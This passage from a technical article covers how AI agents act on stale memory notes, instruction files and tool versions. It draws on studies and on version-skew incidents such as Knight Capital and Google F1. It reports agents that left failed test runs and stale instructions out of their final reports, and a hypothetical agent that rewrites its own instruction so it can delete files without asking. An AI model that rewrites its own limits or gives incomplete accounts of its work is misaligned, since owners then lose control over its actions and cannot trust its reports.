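where $o_t$ is the result of the action and $U$ covers everything the agent does to its memory, including summarising and deleting.

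Suppose the agent has noted that its search tool returns at most 10 results, and the limit has since risen to 50. At the next search, the agent retrieves this note, splits the query by year, gets fewer than 10 results for each year, and notes that splitting works well. The second note is true under either limit, but it makes the agent less likely to run the single broad search that would reveal the new limit.

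### When an edit reaches the model

Claude Code reads a project's standing instructions from `CLAUDE.md`. If a user asks Claude to remember a rule, Claude adds it to that file. According to Anthropic's *Give Claude context*, as it stood in May 2026, Claude Code reads the file when a session starts, not on each turn. An edit made during a session doesn't reach the model until the user runs `/compact` (which condenses the conversation), opens the file through `/memory`, or starts a new session.

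An earlier version of Anthropic's article gave a stricter rule, under which no edit took effect until a new session. An agent that learned the earlier rule could be wrong about how its instructions load.

Anthropic's current documentation gives different loading times for other text and settings:

| Text or setting | When Claude Code loads or applies it |
|---|---|
| `CLAUDE.md` in the working folder or above it | At the start of the session |
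| `CLAUDE.md` in a subfolder | When Claude first reads or edits another file there |
| Rule limited to certain files | When Claude works with a matching file |
| Claude's own notes ("auto memory") | At the start of each conversation |
| Choice of which instruction files to read | From the user's next message |

An agent that edits a subfolder's instructions before working there will probably get the new text in the same session. If it edits the main instruction file, the harness normally keeps the old copy in the model's input.

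*Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that coding agents' harnesses put each skill's name and description in the system prompt and add the main text only when the agent activates the skill. An agent that rewrites a skill before activating it should therefore get the new text. If it has already activated the skill, the old text is still in the conversation. If it has also changed the description, the model may see the old description in the system prompt alongside the new procedure.

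A hook is a program that the harness runs at a set point. Claude Code can run one before each tool call to block certain actions, regardless of what the model decides. As with a tool, a hook's behavior depends on the version the harness executes, and the model may have no text describing that version.

A new instruction, unlike an edited program, can affect the agent before the harness loads it, because the model has just written it into its own conversation. Until the harness reloads the file, the model's input contains both the old copy and the edit, and the model may follow either. A second session that was already open has only the old copy, much like the OpenClaw conversation that kept its old model.

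An edit can also switch off instructions in another file. By default, Claude Code reads `AGENTS.md`, a file that other coding agents also use, only if it finds no `CLAUDE.md` or `CLAUDE.local.md` in the working folder or above. If an agent creates a `CLAUDE.local.md` to store one new rule in a project that relies on `AGENTS.md`, the next session loads the new rule but nothing from `AGENTS.md`, even though `AGENTS.md` is unchanged.

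### A test command for a folder that had moved

An instruction file can load correctly and still be out of date. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three outdated lines from real software projects. Each was correct until the developers moved some code, and each remained through later edits to its file. One gave a command for running tests in a folder that no longer existed. Another named an old folder in its steps for adding a component, and the third pointed to the former location of some code.

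The researchers gave agents 22 bugs to fix in these projects, with the line left as it was, corrected, or removed. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 732 runs in total, all in Claude Code. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent used the old path.

| Instruction | Stale line | Corrected line | Line removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
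| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

None of the tasks in the last row required the file named in the outdated line, so the line had no effect. When a task did involve the outdated line, agents usually followed it, and they mentioned the instruction file beforehand in only 2 of the 133 runs in which they used an old path.

The stale test command failed but appeared to succeed. Because the folder was gone, the testing program ran no tests and exited with an error. But the agents had passed its output through another command, such as `tail`, which shows only the last few lines, and the shell reported that command's success instead of the error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, its first check of the fix ran no tests. This never happened in its 40 runs with the corrected command.

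The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run and usually found the new path within a few calls. Sonnet typically needed 7.8 tool calls per run with the stale test command and 5.8 with the corrected one. That difference is tentative because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and the researchers could not detect a difference in the other cases. Sonnet also needed 7.8 calls when the command was removed, because it had to work out how to run the tests. Without the procedure, some agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the code.

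No agent corrected the line in the instruction file or recommended correcting it, and only 21 of the 133 final reports mentioned the problem. Leaving the file alone was defensible because the agents' task was to fix a bug, but the next session will load the same line. Whether Sonnet reported the missing test folder seems to have depended on when it ran into the problem. When the bug report named the faulty function, Sonnet usually ran into it while checking its fix, and it reported the missing folder in 17 of 20 runs. In the 20 runs where it ran into the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug, it never reported it.

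Claude Code now has an audit command that asks Claude to look for instructions referring to missing files and propose corrections. This could catch the reference to the old test folder. An outdated line about the agent's own search limit would be harder to find, because no file is missing and no command fails.

Agents also follow outdated instructions that cause no error. Mehtiyev and colleagues describe an experiment by Xu and Wu in which instruction files prescribed coding conventions that conflicted with the existing code. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1% of the scored choices, and Claude Code often acknowledged the conflict as it did so. Adding one sentence that told the agents to prioritize the existing code reversed this tendency.

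### How much behaviour depends on the loaded skill

Wang and colleagues measured how differently agents act with old and new versions of the same skill. They reconstructed the histories of 3,159 skills in public code repositories and looked for revisions that added a rule they could check automatically, such as an instruction to run a specific command. About 38% of the changes to these skills carried the signature of an AI agent or bot, so agents probably already do much of this editing.

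In 80 tasks based on such revisions, the researchers gave agents a sandbox with the project's current code and asked them to do something that required the new rule. The runs differed only in which version of the skill was in the prompt. The table shows how often the agent took the required action.

| Model | Old skill | New skill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 42% | 58% |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 42% | 62% |
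| Devstral Small | 44% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 81% |

The average gain was 23 percentage points. It was 22 points on the 62 tasks where everything the old skill named still existed, so the result is not explained by some old skills naming files that no longer existed.

The finished work improved less. Reviewers who did not know which version of the skill an agent had used judged its work correct 10 percentage points more often with the new version, averaged over the three agents they assessed. The tasks were also chosen to need the new rule. In a hand-labelled sample of later changes to the same parts of the projects, only about a quarter needed it, so an outdated skill would often make no difference.

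In these runs the skill's text was already in the prompt. When agents had to open the skill themselves, as they do in real tools, the average gain fell to 12 points, partly because the sandbox displayed only the first and last 2,000 characters of a command's output. For the two agents the researchers examined, the new rule appeared in only about 70% of the reads. An agent could therefore correctly report that it had opened the latest version of a skill without seeing the sentence that changed.

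Even when the rule appeared, Qwen 3.5-27B took the required action in only 61% of runs, compared with 88% for Sonnet 4.5. As in Lin and colleagues' study, these agents had no older version to remember.

### Old and new facts in the same memory

An agent that writes a new note often keeps the old one. Two benchmarks test what happens when both notes remain, using facts about people and public life. Their scores do not measure how often agents are wrong about their own tools, though notes about tools could fail in the same ways.

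*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice, without being told, that a later remark has made an earlier one out of date. For example, a user talks about cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The benchmark contains 400 such scenarios, each with three kinds of question. One is a direct question about whether the user still cycles to work. Another presupposes that they do, such as a request for a maintenance plan for a bike they ride daily. The last is an ordinary request that depends on the change, such as a commuting plan for the week.

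The best existing model in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. When both remarks concerned the same fact, such as the city where the user lives, it recognised the change in 92% of cases when asked directly. When the question assumed the old fact was still true, it avoided the mistake in only 30%. An agent might likewise answer correctly when asked whether its search still returns only ten results, yet accept the outdated limit in a request that begins "Since the search only returns ten results".

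Chao and colleagues also built CUPMem, a memory system that checks whether older memories still hold whenever new information arrives. It scored 68.0% using the small model GPT-4o mini, compared with 8.7% for the model alone. Most of its lead over Gemini came from questions that assumed the old fact. It did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests, so correcting the memory did not ensure that answers used the correction.

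*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tests a simpler failure, in which a memory search returns the wrong version. The benchmark stores successive versions of 892 real facts that changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for, and then asks for the current version. Ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of the test questions, because the old and new statements match the question about equally well.

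Sorting the closest matches by date raised the share of questions with the current version in first place from 46.4% to 92.5%, but the old version was still in the list given to the model. Accuracy then fell from 55.8% to 32.9% for Qwen2.5 14B and rose slightly for the other model tested. Qwen's accuracy was 97.9% with a method that overwrote old statements and 95.7% with one that kept all the versions but showed the year of each.

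Overwriting also has risks. The software has to recognise that two statements concern the same thing, and the method that scored 97.9% did this by looking for full names. When later statements used shortened names, it ranked the current fact first for only 16.9% of questions, down from 97.2%. An agent that writes "search tool" in one note and "doc search" in another could have the same problem. In a test of a different method, the model used to select what to overwrite also deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement did not mention.

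For notes about tools, dating each entry seems the safer first step, provided the dates are reliable. The entry also has to describe the new behaviour explicitly, since the update notice in the calendar experiment included a date and a version number but barely helped.

A system can also record that a fact is outdated but not use that record when it searches. Graphiti, a memory system already in use, marked most of the superseded facts as invalid, but its default search did not use the marks and ranked the current fact first for 34.7% of questions. When Murshed changed the search to put valid facts first, this rose to 83.3%.

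### Which notes agents check

An agent could avoid many of these errors by checking a note against its source before acting on it. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests which notes agents choose to check when they cannot check them all. The agent inherits six one-line notes about a business. One prohibits reusing a targeted discount because customers left after an earlier trial. A later record withdraws the prohibition, but the note stays the same.

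Each note links to its source, and looking up the source also returns any newer record that replaces it. The agent can look up only two of the six sources. A competitor then cuts its prices, which makes the discount tempting.

Agents looked up the source of the prohibition in about one episode in five. When the prohibition had lapsed, 77.3% of their decisions followed the outdated note. When Nakayashiki replaced one of the agent's two lookups with the source of the prohibition, 145 of 150 decisions followed the current record, up from 34.

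A further experiment varied the number of lookups:

| Lookups allowed | Checked the prohibition | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 of 6 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 of 6 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 of 6 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

Agents therefore neglected the prohibition only when lookups were scarce. When Nakayashiki removed the prohibition from the note and kept the rest, agents with two lookups checked the note in 66.9% of episodes. A firm rule may look settled to agents and make other notes seem more worth checking, but the experiment does not establish that this is the reason.

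Showing agents the date of the latest record for each note did not measurably help, but a one-sentence instruction to prefer notes that state a limit or prohibition helped. In a version with three such notes, the instruction raised the number of decisions that followed the current record from 16 of 150 to all 150. The outdated prohibition happened to concern the most tempting action, so the instruction may work less well when the prohibition concerns a less tempting one.

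Notes about tools are often prohibitions. An agent might write, "Never use the delete command, because it erases files permanently." If it later changes the command to archive files instead, the old note still looks like a settled rule. The agent may keep avoiding a command that is now safe, and because it avoids the command, it won't discover the change by using it.

### Restoring a file without restoring the agent

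Tallam (2026) argues in *Layered Mutability* that reverting a bad edit to an instruction file may not restore an agent's old behaviour, because the notes the agent wrote under the edited instruction remain.

Suppose an agent that manages a shared drive has the instruction "Ask before deleting duplicates." On Monday it changes this to "Delete duplicates without asking." On Tuesday it removes 40 files and notes, "The owner is happy for duplicates to go immediately. No complaints." On Friday the owner discovers the edit and restores the instruction file to its original wording.

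The next session loads both the instruction to ask and the note that the owner does not mind. If the agent relies on the note, it acts on a permission that the owner has withdrawn. Its self-model is then stale even though the instruction file is correct and loaded. Searching the notes for the withdrawn sentence would miss this note, because it uses different words. Deleting all the notes from that week would remove it, but would also remove anything useful the agent had learned about where the duplicates come from.

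In Wang and colleagues' tests with single answers, deleting a rule from a skill reduced compliance with that rule by 27 to 33 percentage points. But those models had no notes from when the rule applied.

Tallam tested the case with notes in a small experiment. An agent using GPT-4.1 mini started with a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for short, decisive answers, then had the agent talk with users who rewarded speed and confidence. The agent decided what to remember from these conversations. Tallam then restored the first description and kept the memory.

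The agent answered five difficult requests, such as whether to install a security patch with incomplete information. A second model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 for the original agent, 7.0 with the new description and the memory, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that remained was

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

This fits the argument, but the experiment was small and does not show that the withdrawn description caused the remaining change. Tallam did not test an agent that kept the original description throughout. Such an agent might have stored the same preferences, because the users had asked for speed and confidence.

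A second experiment, with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, measured how much the answers differed in meaning from the original agent's. After the restoration, the difference was still about 80% as large as before. But the memory in this experiment was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers that Tallam had written in advance, and none of it came from the edited instruction. Tallam acknowledges that adding text to the model's input could have produced the shift by itself.

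The claim that a withdrawn instruction continues to affect an agent through its notes still rests mainly on argument. A direct test would compare two agents that have done the same tasks and end with the same original instruction file. One would have notes written under the edited instruction, and the other would have notes written under the original.

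## Version skew between servers: Knight Capital, storage upgrades and database schemas

Going back to an old version can also fail in ordinary software that runs on many servers. Engineers usually update such software a few servers at a time, so old and new versions run side by side for a while. Industrial Empathy's *Version Skew* attributes this mismatch to deployment not being atomic, meaning that the change does not happen everywhere at once. An agent has the same problem on a smaller scale when its tools, definitions and notes pick up an edit at different times. The problem is much better documented in multi-server software, where the records include a failure with known losses and a method of prevention that comes with a proof.

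### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, after one of its eight order-routing servers ran old code. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

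Knight's router, SMARS, received customers' orders ("parent" orders) and sent one or more "child" orders to the exchanges to fill them. In July 2012, Knight added code to SMARS for a new retail trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight meant this code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. An order with the flag set to "yes" went to the retail programme on a server with the new code, but started Power Peg on a server with the old code.

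Power Peg used to count the shares it had traded and stop once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved this count to a different part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the order was filled.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician did not copy it to the eighth server, and nobody noticed, because Knight had no procedure that required a second person to check.

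On 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that these orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. From 212 parent orders, SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

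Knight first estimated its loss at about $440 million (*Knight Capital Group Provides Update Regarding August 1st Disruption To Routing*, statement published by Mondo Visione, 2012). In October, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reported the firm's later figure of $461.1 million, which agrees with the SEC's. Knight took a separate charge of $143 million for damage to its brand and competitive position.

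### What Knight's staff believed was running

According to the SEC, no one at Knight realised that the eighth server still had the old code. In the first section's notation, the staff's belief $B$ was that all eight servers had the new code, while $H$ was seven servers with the new code and one with the old.

They had evidence against this belief before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had meant to delete Power Peg from every server, so an error naming it strongly suggested that the old code was still running somewhere. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

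Once the erroneous trading began, staff looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to stop the trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers went back to running the old code, and further parent orders started Power Peg on them. The SEC does not say how much of the loss came after this step.

The removal suggests that staff blamed the new code, although the SEC does not record their reasoning. Knight's statement the next day supports this, since it connected the problem with the "installation of trading software" and said that the firm had since removed the software. The Los Angeles Times' *Big losses from trading glitch send Knight Capital shares plunging* took this to mean that the newly installed software had sent the erroneous orders. In fact, the new software had worked, and the fault was that its installation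 was incomplete.

Staff may also have expected the old code to make SMARS behave as it had in early July, even though the orders had since changed. Knight had not used Power Peg for years, so presumably no orders had been setting its flag. On 1 August, orders for the retail programme did set it, and they kept arriving after staff removed the new code.

Sending a few test orders would have been a poor check. If SMARS had assigned orders to its eight servers at random, the chance that $k$ test orders would all miss the old server would have been

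$$\left(\frac{7}{8}\right)^k$$

If each test order goes to one of the eight servers at random, the chance that every order misses the outdated server is 51% for five orders and 26% for ten, and it takes 23 orders to bring it below 5%. Inspecting every server directly would take only eight checks. The SEC concluded that written procedures requiring a simple double-check could have found the missed server.

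That check would have had to compare the eighth server with the intended release, because the server had never received the new file. An edited tool server that nobody has restarted has the new file on disk, but its process is still running the old code.

### A study of 123 upgrade failures

Knight's reused flag had a different meaning in each version of the code. Similar mismatches occur during normal software upgrades. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) analyses 123 failures in eight open-source systems that store or process data across many machines. It includes only failures that need an upgrade to occur, for instance because one version reads data that another wrote, and excludes bugs that also appear on a fresh installation of the new version.

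The cases came from the projects' public bug trackers. The researchers searched for resolved bugs with "upgrade" in the title for reports from before 2018, and anywhere in the text for later ones. They then drew reports at random from each system in repeated rounds and discarded those that did not describe an upgrade failure. Of the 123 cases, 82 came from the database Cassandra and the file system HDFS, and one came from MapReduce.

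Upgrade failures were unusually serious. Developers gave 38% of them the highest priority, compared with 10% of other bugs (leaving out Cassandra, which uses a different scale). About 67% affected all or most users, compared with 24% of failures in general in an earlier study. Of the 112 cases with enough information, 70 were discovered only after the new version's release. The real gap in severity may be smaller, because users who escape a mild upgrade failure by going back to the old version might never report it.

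In 63% of the cases, the two versions handled data incompatibly. The data was in storage in 60% of these cases and in messages between machines in the other 40%. Usually one version could not parse what the other had written. In about a third of these cases it could, but it gave the data a different meaning, as Knight's eighth server did with the flag. In the messaging system Kafka, for example, a client on version 0.11 sent a request with a time limit set to "default". The server, on version 2.1.0, read the field correctly but failed because its code inferred something from the value that was not true for older clients.

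Version numbers did not always prevent such errors. HDFS files carry a version number, which the software reading them uses to determine which features the files use. Numbers above 24 implied compression. Developers once raised the number for release 0.20 from 19 to 31, although that release did not compress its files. A later release therefore treated a file as compressed and could not read it.

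Another 33% of the failures occurred when the upgrade procedure interfered with normal work. In one HDFS case, a storage machine notified a client that it was about to restart. The client waited 30 seconds, which is enough for an ordinary restart but not for an upgrade, and then marked the machine as bad. It never removed the mark, so it kept avoiding the machine after the upgrade finished. An agent could similarly keep avoiding a tool that failed once during a restart.

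Most of the failures should have been easy to find in advance. None needed more than three machines to reproduce, close to 90% needed no special timing, and over 80% occurred between consecutive major or minor versions. Zhang and colleagues therefore built DUPTester, which upgrades a small cluster while running developers' existing tests. It found 20 previously unknown failures in four systems, and 14 of them crashed the upgraded machine. But it reproduced only five of the 15 failures that the researchers tried from their own collection.

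Their other tool, DUPChecker, compares the data format definitions in two versions without running either. It found 878 incompatibilities in seven systems and classified 700 as errors and 178 as warnings. Each can cause a failure only if the two versions exchange the affected data.

### UpFuzz and failures that nobody had reported

DUPTester can only exercise what existing tests cover. *UpFuzz* (Han, Sruthi P C and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that generates its own tests. The tool runs sequences of commands on the old version of a storage system and looks at the data the system will save. If a sequence produces an unusual combination of data, especially in a format the new version has changed, UpFuzz builds further tests from it. It then upgrades the cluster and compares the old and new versions' answers to the same queries.

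UpFuzz found 15 previously unknown failures caused by incompatible data formats in recent stable versions of Cassandra, HBase and HDFS. Developers confirmed eight of them and had fixed three by publication. Six crashed the cluster, and four lost or corrupted data. In one Cassandra failure, a user creates a row and an index, empties the table and then drops the index. After the upgrade, the deleted data comes back, which a monitor that checks only for crashes would probably miss.

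Han and colleagues used UpFuzz to test only full-stop upgrades, in which every machine shuts down before the new version starts. In all 15 failures, the new version runs alone and mishandles what the old one left on disk, whereas at Knight the old and new programs ran side by side. UpFuzz might have found more failures in rolling upgrades, in which machines restart in turn.

### Why these counts are not failure rates

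Neither study counted the upgrades that succeeded, and the accounts of OpenClaw's failures had the same problem. The figures of 123 and 15 therefore don't show how likely the next upgrade is to fail. Twenty failures would be a rate of 10% in 200 upgrades, but 0.1% in 20,000.

Zhang and colleagues point out that an earlier random sample of 198 failures in distributed systems contained only seven upgrade failures. This suggests upgrade failures are a small share of all reported failures, but engineers also spend far more time running systems than upgrading them.

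Counts also depend on how hard people look. Users and developers report only about one or two data-format failures a year in the systems that UpFuzz tested, but UpFuzz found 15. Most of those may have gone unreported because few users happened to run the right combination of commands before an upgrade.

Even the leading cause of failed upgrades varies with where the cases come from. In *Why Do Upgrades Fail and What Can We Do about It?* (2009), Dumitraş and Narasimhan cite a survey in which system administrators named broken dependencies and altered system behaviour as the leading causes. In the 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues, broken dependencies on software libraries caused 2% of the failures. The administrators described everything that went wrong at their workplaces, while Zhang and colleagues used trackers where developers record defects in their own software.

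The 50 administrators in the same survey estimated that 8.6% of upgrades failed on average, and some put the figure as high as 50%. These are estimates from memory, and the people who ran the survey cautioned that it was not statistically rigorous. For simple mistakes, such as a typing error in a configuration file, Dumitraş and Narasimhan combined two small studies and estimated a rate of 14.6% of upgrades, with a confidence interval from 0% to 38%.

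### A rollback that increased errors

Knight's staff made matters worse by going back to the old code, and a team at OpenAI later had a similar experience. Robbie Ostrow, who works on infrastructure and reliability there, described it in *Escaping Version Skew*, a March 2026 conference talk. The speaker notes, in the source files of *jsoncompat 0.3.1* on Docs.rs, give the details.

ChatGPT ran on many copies of the same program that shared a cache of login information. During an update, copies with the new version could read both the old and new cache formats, but they began writing entries in the new format, which copies with the old version couldn't read. A request could therefore fail when an old copy tried to read an entry that a new copy had written.

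The team saw errors rising during the update and rolled it back, which increased them. A simplified model shows why. Let $p$ be the share of copies on the new version and $w$ the share of cache entries in the new format. If each request reads one entry through a randomly chosen copy, the share of requests that fail is

$$f = w(1-p)$$

Suppose half the copies are new and 20% of the entries are in the new format, so 10% of requests fail. Rolling back sets $p$ to 0 and raises the failure rate to 20% until the new entries expire, whereas completing the update sets $p$ to 1 and stops the failures. In the real incident, errors reached up to 15% and lasted about 30 minutes. By the time the team understood the cause, the rollback had finished and the safest course was to wait for the cache to expire.

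At both Knight and OpenAI, the rollback restored the old code but left behind inputs it could not handle, flagged orders at Knight and new cache entries at OpenAI. Other upgrades have caused the same problem. Dumitraş and Narasimhan mention a 19-hour outage at the internet provider AOL in 1996 that continued after a rollback because the upgrade had corrupted the routing tables. DUPTester found that Cassandra 4.0 will not start on certain old data, but first writes log files that crash version 3.11.4 if the user goes back to it.

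The team could have made the change more safely by first releasing a version that could read both formats but still wrote the old one. Once every copy had that version and nobody would need to roll back past it, the team could have started writing the new format. Industrial Empathy describes this practice and says Amazon calls a variant of it two-phase deployment.

Ostrow doubts that people can keep track of such sequences by hand, and observes that humans, agents and tests all tend to reason about one version at a time. The talk recommends that software check each change automatically. Let $L(S)$ be the set of all values that a format definition $S$ allows. Old readers can accept everything from new writers if

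$$L(\text{new}) \subseteq L(\text{old})$$

This condition fails if the search tool from earlier sections used to allow limits from 1 to 10 and now allows 1 to 50, because an old reader cannot accept a request with a limit of 11. A new reader can still accept every old request. Ostrow also recommends marking each piece of data with the version that wrote it and having readers accept the last few versions.

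The comparison of sets would not have detected the problem with Knight's flag, because both versions allowed the value "yes" and only its meaning had changed. A new name for the flag would probably have been safer, since the old code would have had no instruction to start Power Peg in response to it.

### Adding an index in Google's F1 database

Some changes need more than one intermediate release. *Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1* (Rae, Rollins and colleagues, 2013) explains how Google handled them in F1, the database behind its advertising business. F1 ran on hundreds of servers that read and wrote the same data. Each server kept in memory a copy of the schema, which describes the database's tables, columns and indexes. Google could not take the database offline, because that would cost revenue. It also could not switch all the servers to a new schema at once, because F1 had no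 reliable list of which servers were running.

Suppose Google adds an index by city to a table of customers. The index is a separate list that lets the database find everyone in a city without reading the whole table. Server A has loaded the new schema, but server B still has the old one.

1. A customer in Leeds signs up through server A, which stores the customer's row and adds an entry under Leeds to the index.
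2. The customer closes the account through server B, which deletes the row. Its schema contains no index, so it leaves the entry in place.

The entry now points to a row that does not exist, and a search that uses only the index still returns the deleted customer. This "dangling" entry remains even after server B loads the new schema. Conversely, if a customer signs up through server B, that server adds no index entry, and server A's search by city misses the customer. In both cases, each server has followed its own schema correctly.

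F1 avoids these errors by adding two temporary stages, "delete-only" and "write-only", before an index becomes "public" and ready for normal use.

| Stage of the index | Servers add entries | Servers remove entries | Servers use it for searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No | No | No |
| Delete-only | No | Yes | No |
| Write-only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The index passes through the stages in this order, and at any moment two servers may differ by at most one stage. When servers are split between absent and delete-only, none of them adds entries, so no entry can be left pointing to a deleted row. When they are split between delete-only and write-only, the write-only servers add entries, but every server removes an entry when it deletes the row. Some rows still have no entry, which does no harm because no server searches the index yet.

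When every server has reached the write-only stage, a background process adds the missing index entries for older rows. F1 then makes the index public. Servers still in the write-only stage keep the index complete, so servers in the public stage can rely on it.

Skipping a stage would bring the errors back. Without the delete-only stage, a server in the absent stage could delete a row but leave behind the entry that a write-only server had made. If the write-only stage were skipped, a delete-only server could add a row that a public server's search would miss.

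Rae and colleagues define formally what makes a step safe. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the schemas before and after the step, $d$ any stored data, and $d \models S$ the statement that $d$ is consistent with schema $S$. For an index, consistency means among other things that every entry points to an existing row and that a public index has an entry for every row. The step is safe if, for all data consistent with both schemas and all operations $op$,

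$$op_{S_1}(d) \models S_2 \quad \text{and} \quad op_{S_2}(d) \models S_1$$

Whatever a server does under one schema must leave the data valid under the other. This condition is symmetric in $S_1$ and $S_2$, so any step that is safe forwards is also safe backwards. F1 drops an index by going through the same stages in reverse. OpenAI's cache update did not meet the condition, because new copies could write entries that were invalid for old ones.

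### How leases limit F1 to two versions

The stages protect the data only if no server falls two stages behind. F1 enforces this with leases. A lease lets a server use its copy of the schema for a limited time, typically several minutes. To renew the lease, the server rereads the current schema from a fixed place in the shared storage. If it cannot, it shuts down. F1 also publishes at most one new schema per lease period.

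Suppose a lease lasts five minutes and F1 publishes the delete-only schema at 12:00. By 12:05, every server has either loaded it or stopped, so no working server is still in the absent stage and F1 can publish the write-only schema at 12:06. If F1 published it at 12:02 instead, a server that last renewed its lease at 11:59 could still be using the schema without the index while others were adding index entries.

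A slow write could break this rule, because a server might prepare it under one schema and finish it two schemas later. F1 therefore gives each write a deadline, and the storage system rejects the write once the lease on its schema has expired.

The limit can't be lower than two, because servers that update at different times always pass through a period with two versions. Rae and colleagues could have allowed more, but decided that extra versions would make the system much harder to reason about for little benefit.

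By 2013, Google had used the method for hundreds of schema changes without downtime. Writing out the formal model also exposed two subtle bugs in the production system. But a typical change took 10 to 20 minutes, even when F1 did not have to fill in older data. In logs covering 19 changes, the median write took 179 milliseconds during a change, compared with 107 milliseconds at other times, though the median query slowed by only 3.5%.

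A similar rule might have saved Knight. Knight's technician had to copy the new code to each server, and the one that didn't get it kept running the old version. F1's servers fetch the schema themselves and stop if they fail to get it. However, F1's leases cover only the schema, and Knight would have needed a lease on the program itself.

Dumitraş and Narasimhan prefer to avoid mixed versions. Their system, Imago, installs the new version on separate resources, copies the data across while the old version keeps working, and then switches over in a single step. When they deliberately introduced upgrade mistakes, the service stayed available more of the time with Imago than with rolling upgrades. The drawback is that Imago needs enough resources to hold both versions at once. Coding agents that edit a copy of themselves and start it as a new agent work in much the same way.

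### What carries over to a single agent

An agent's edit to its own tools is rarely atomic either. When it renames the search tool's `max_results` argument to `limit`, the server, the tool definition and the agent's notes change at different times. The agent may also have written a nightly script that calls the server and still uses the old name. Until all of these match, some parts write requests in a different form from the one others read.

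The agent can make this change in stages, as F1 does. It first changes the server to accept both names and restarts it, then updates the definition, the notes and the script. It removes `max_results` only after calls using that name stop appearing in the server's log. Ostrow recommends retiring old formats the same way. At any point before the removal, the agent can go back one stage without breaking anything.

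Staging matters more when several agents or servers work together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which a coordinating program built for version 2.1 of an agent's interface connects to agents still running version 1.3. It recommends messages that older versions can handle and tests that deliberately mix versions. The same advice applies when a company updates the servers behind a tool one at a time.

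An agent that sees errors after an edit may well restore the old file, as Knight and OpenAI did. It should first check what the new version has already changed. If the edited search tool has saved results in a new format, the old tool may be unable to read them, and finishing the change could be safer than undoing it.

Unlike Google, a single agent can often stop all its tools and restart them together, so that old and new programs never run side by side. But the new programs may still mishandle data that the old ones left behind. Of the failures that Zhang and colleagues studied, 57% could occur in a full-stop upgrade like this.

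The comparison does not hold for language models. Once an F1 server has loaded a new schema, its new operations follow that schema regardless of what it did before. A language model still has its old calls and notes after its tools change, and in the calendar experiment a current tool definition was not enough to correct about half of the agents with out-of-date experience.

F1's proof also assumes that a server in the delete-only stage never adds an entry. No such guarantee exists for a model, which may follow its current definition or repeat a ten-version-old call from its notes. Leases could limit the harness's software to two adjacent versions, but they would not limit the age of the text the model acts on.

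A tool server could refuse some outdated calls, much as F1's storage refuses a write after its schema's lease has expired. The harness would mark each call with the version of the tool definition that the model had received. The server could then refuse a call written before the definition changed, but it would still accept an old call that the model repeats after receiving the new definition, because the harness would mark that call with the current version.

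## Tool calls that change meaning before they run

A call that matches the current tool definition can still go wrong if the program behind the tool changes before the call runs. The text of the call stays the same, but the new program gives it a different effect. Researchers who studied this failure in September 2026 named it "schema-epoch drift", where an epoch is one version of the tool in service.

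### How long a call can wait

A harness can hold a call for a long time before running it, for example while a person decides whether to approve it. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's software kit for building agents, explains how a developer can save a paused run, shut the program down and resume after the user has decided. LangChain's framework LangGraph also saves a paused run and waits indefinitely. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* allows for waits of "months or longer". The tool's operator may have updated the tool several times before the call runs.

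A reconnection or a gradual update can create the same gap within seconds. In earlier versions of MCP, a session ID could tie a client to one copy of the server. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains that the 28 July version made each call a self-contained request that any copy can handle. GitHub's own server already supports this version. The change makes it easier to run many copies, but if an operator updates them one at a time, the copy that receives a call may run a different version of the server from the copy that supplied the tool's definition.

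The new protocol also lets a server ask the user for confirmation during a call. The client then resends the original call with the answer, according to the Model Context Protocol blog, and this second request could reach a different copy of the server too.

An ordinary MCP request contains the tool's name, the arguments and the version of the protocol, but not the version of the tool definition that the model was using. A notification that the tool list has changed helps only with later calls, because the model has already written the current one.

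### A private repository that becomes public

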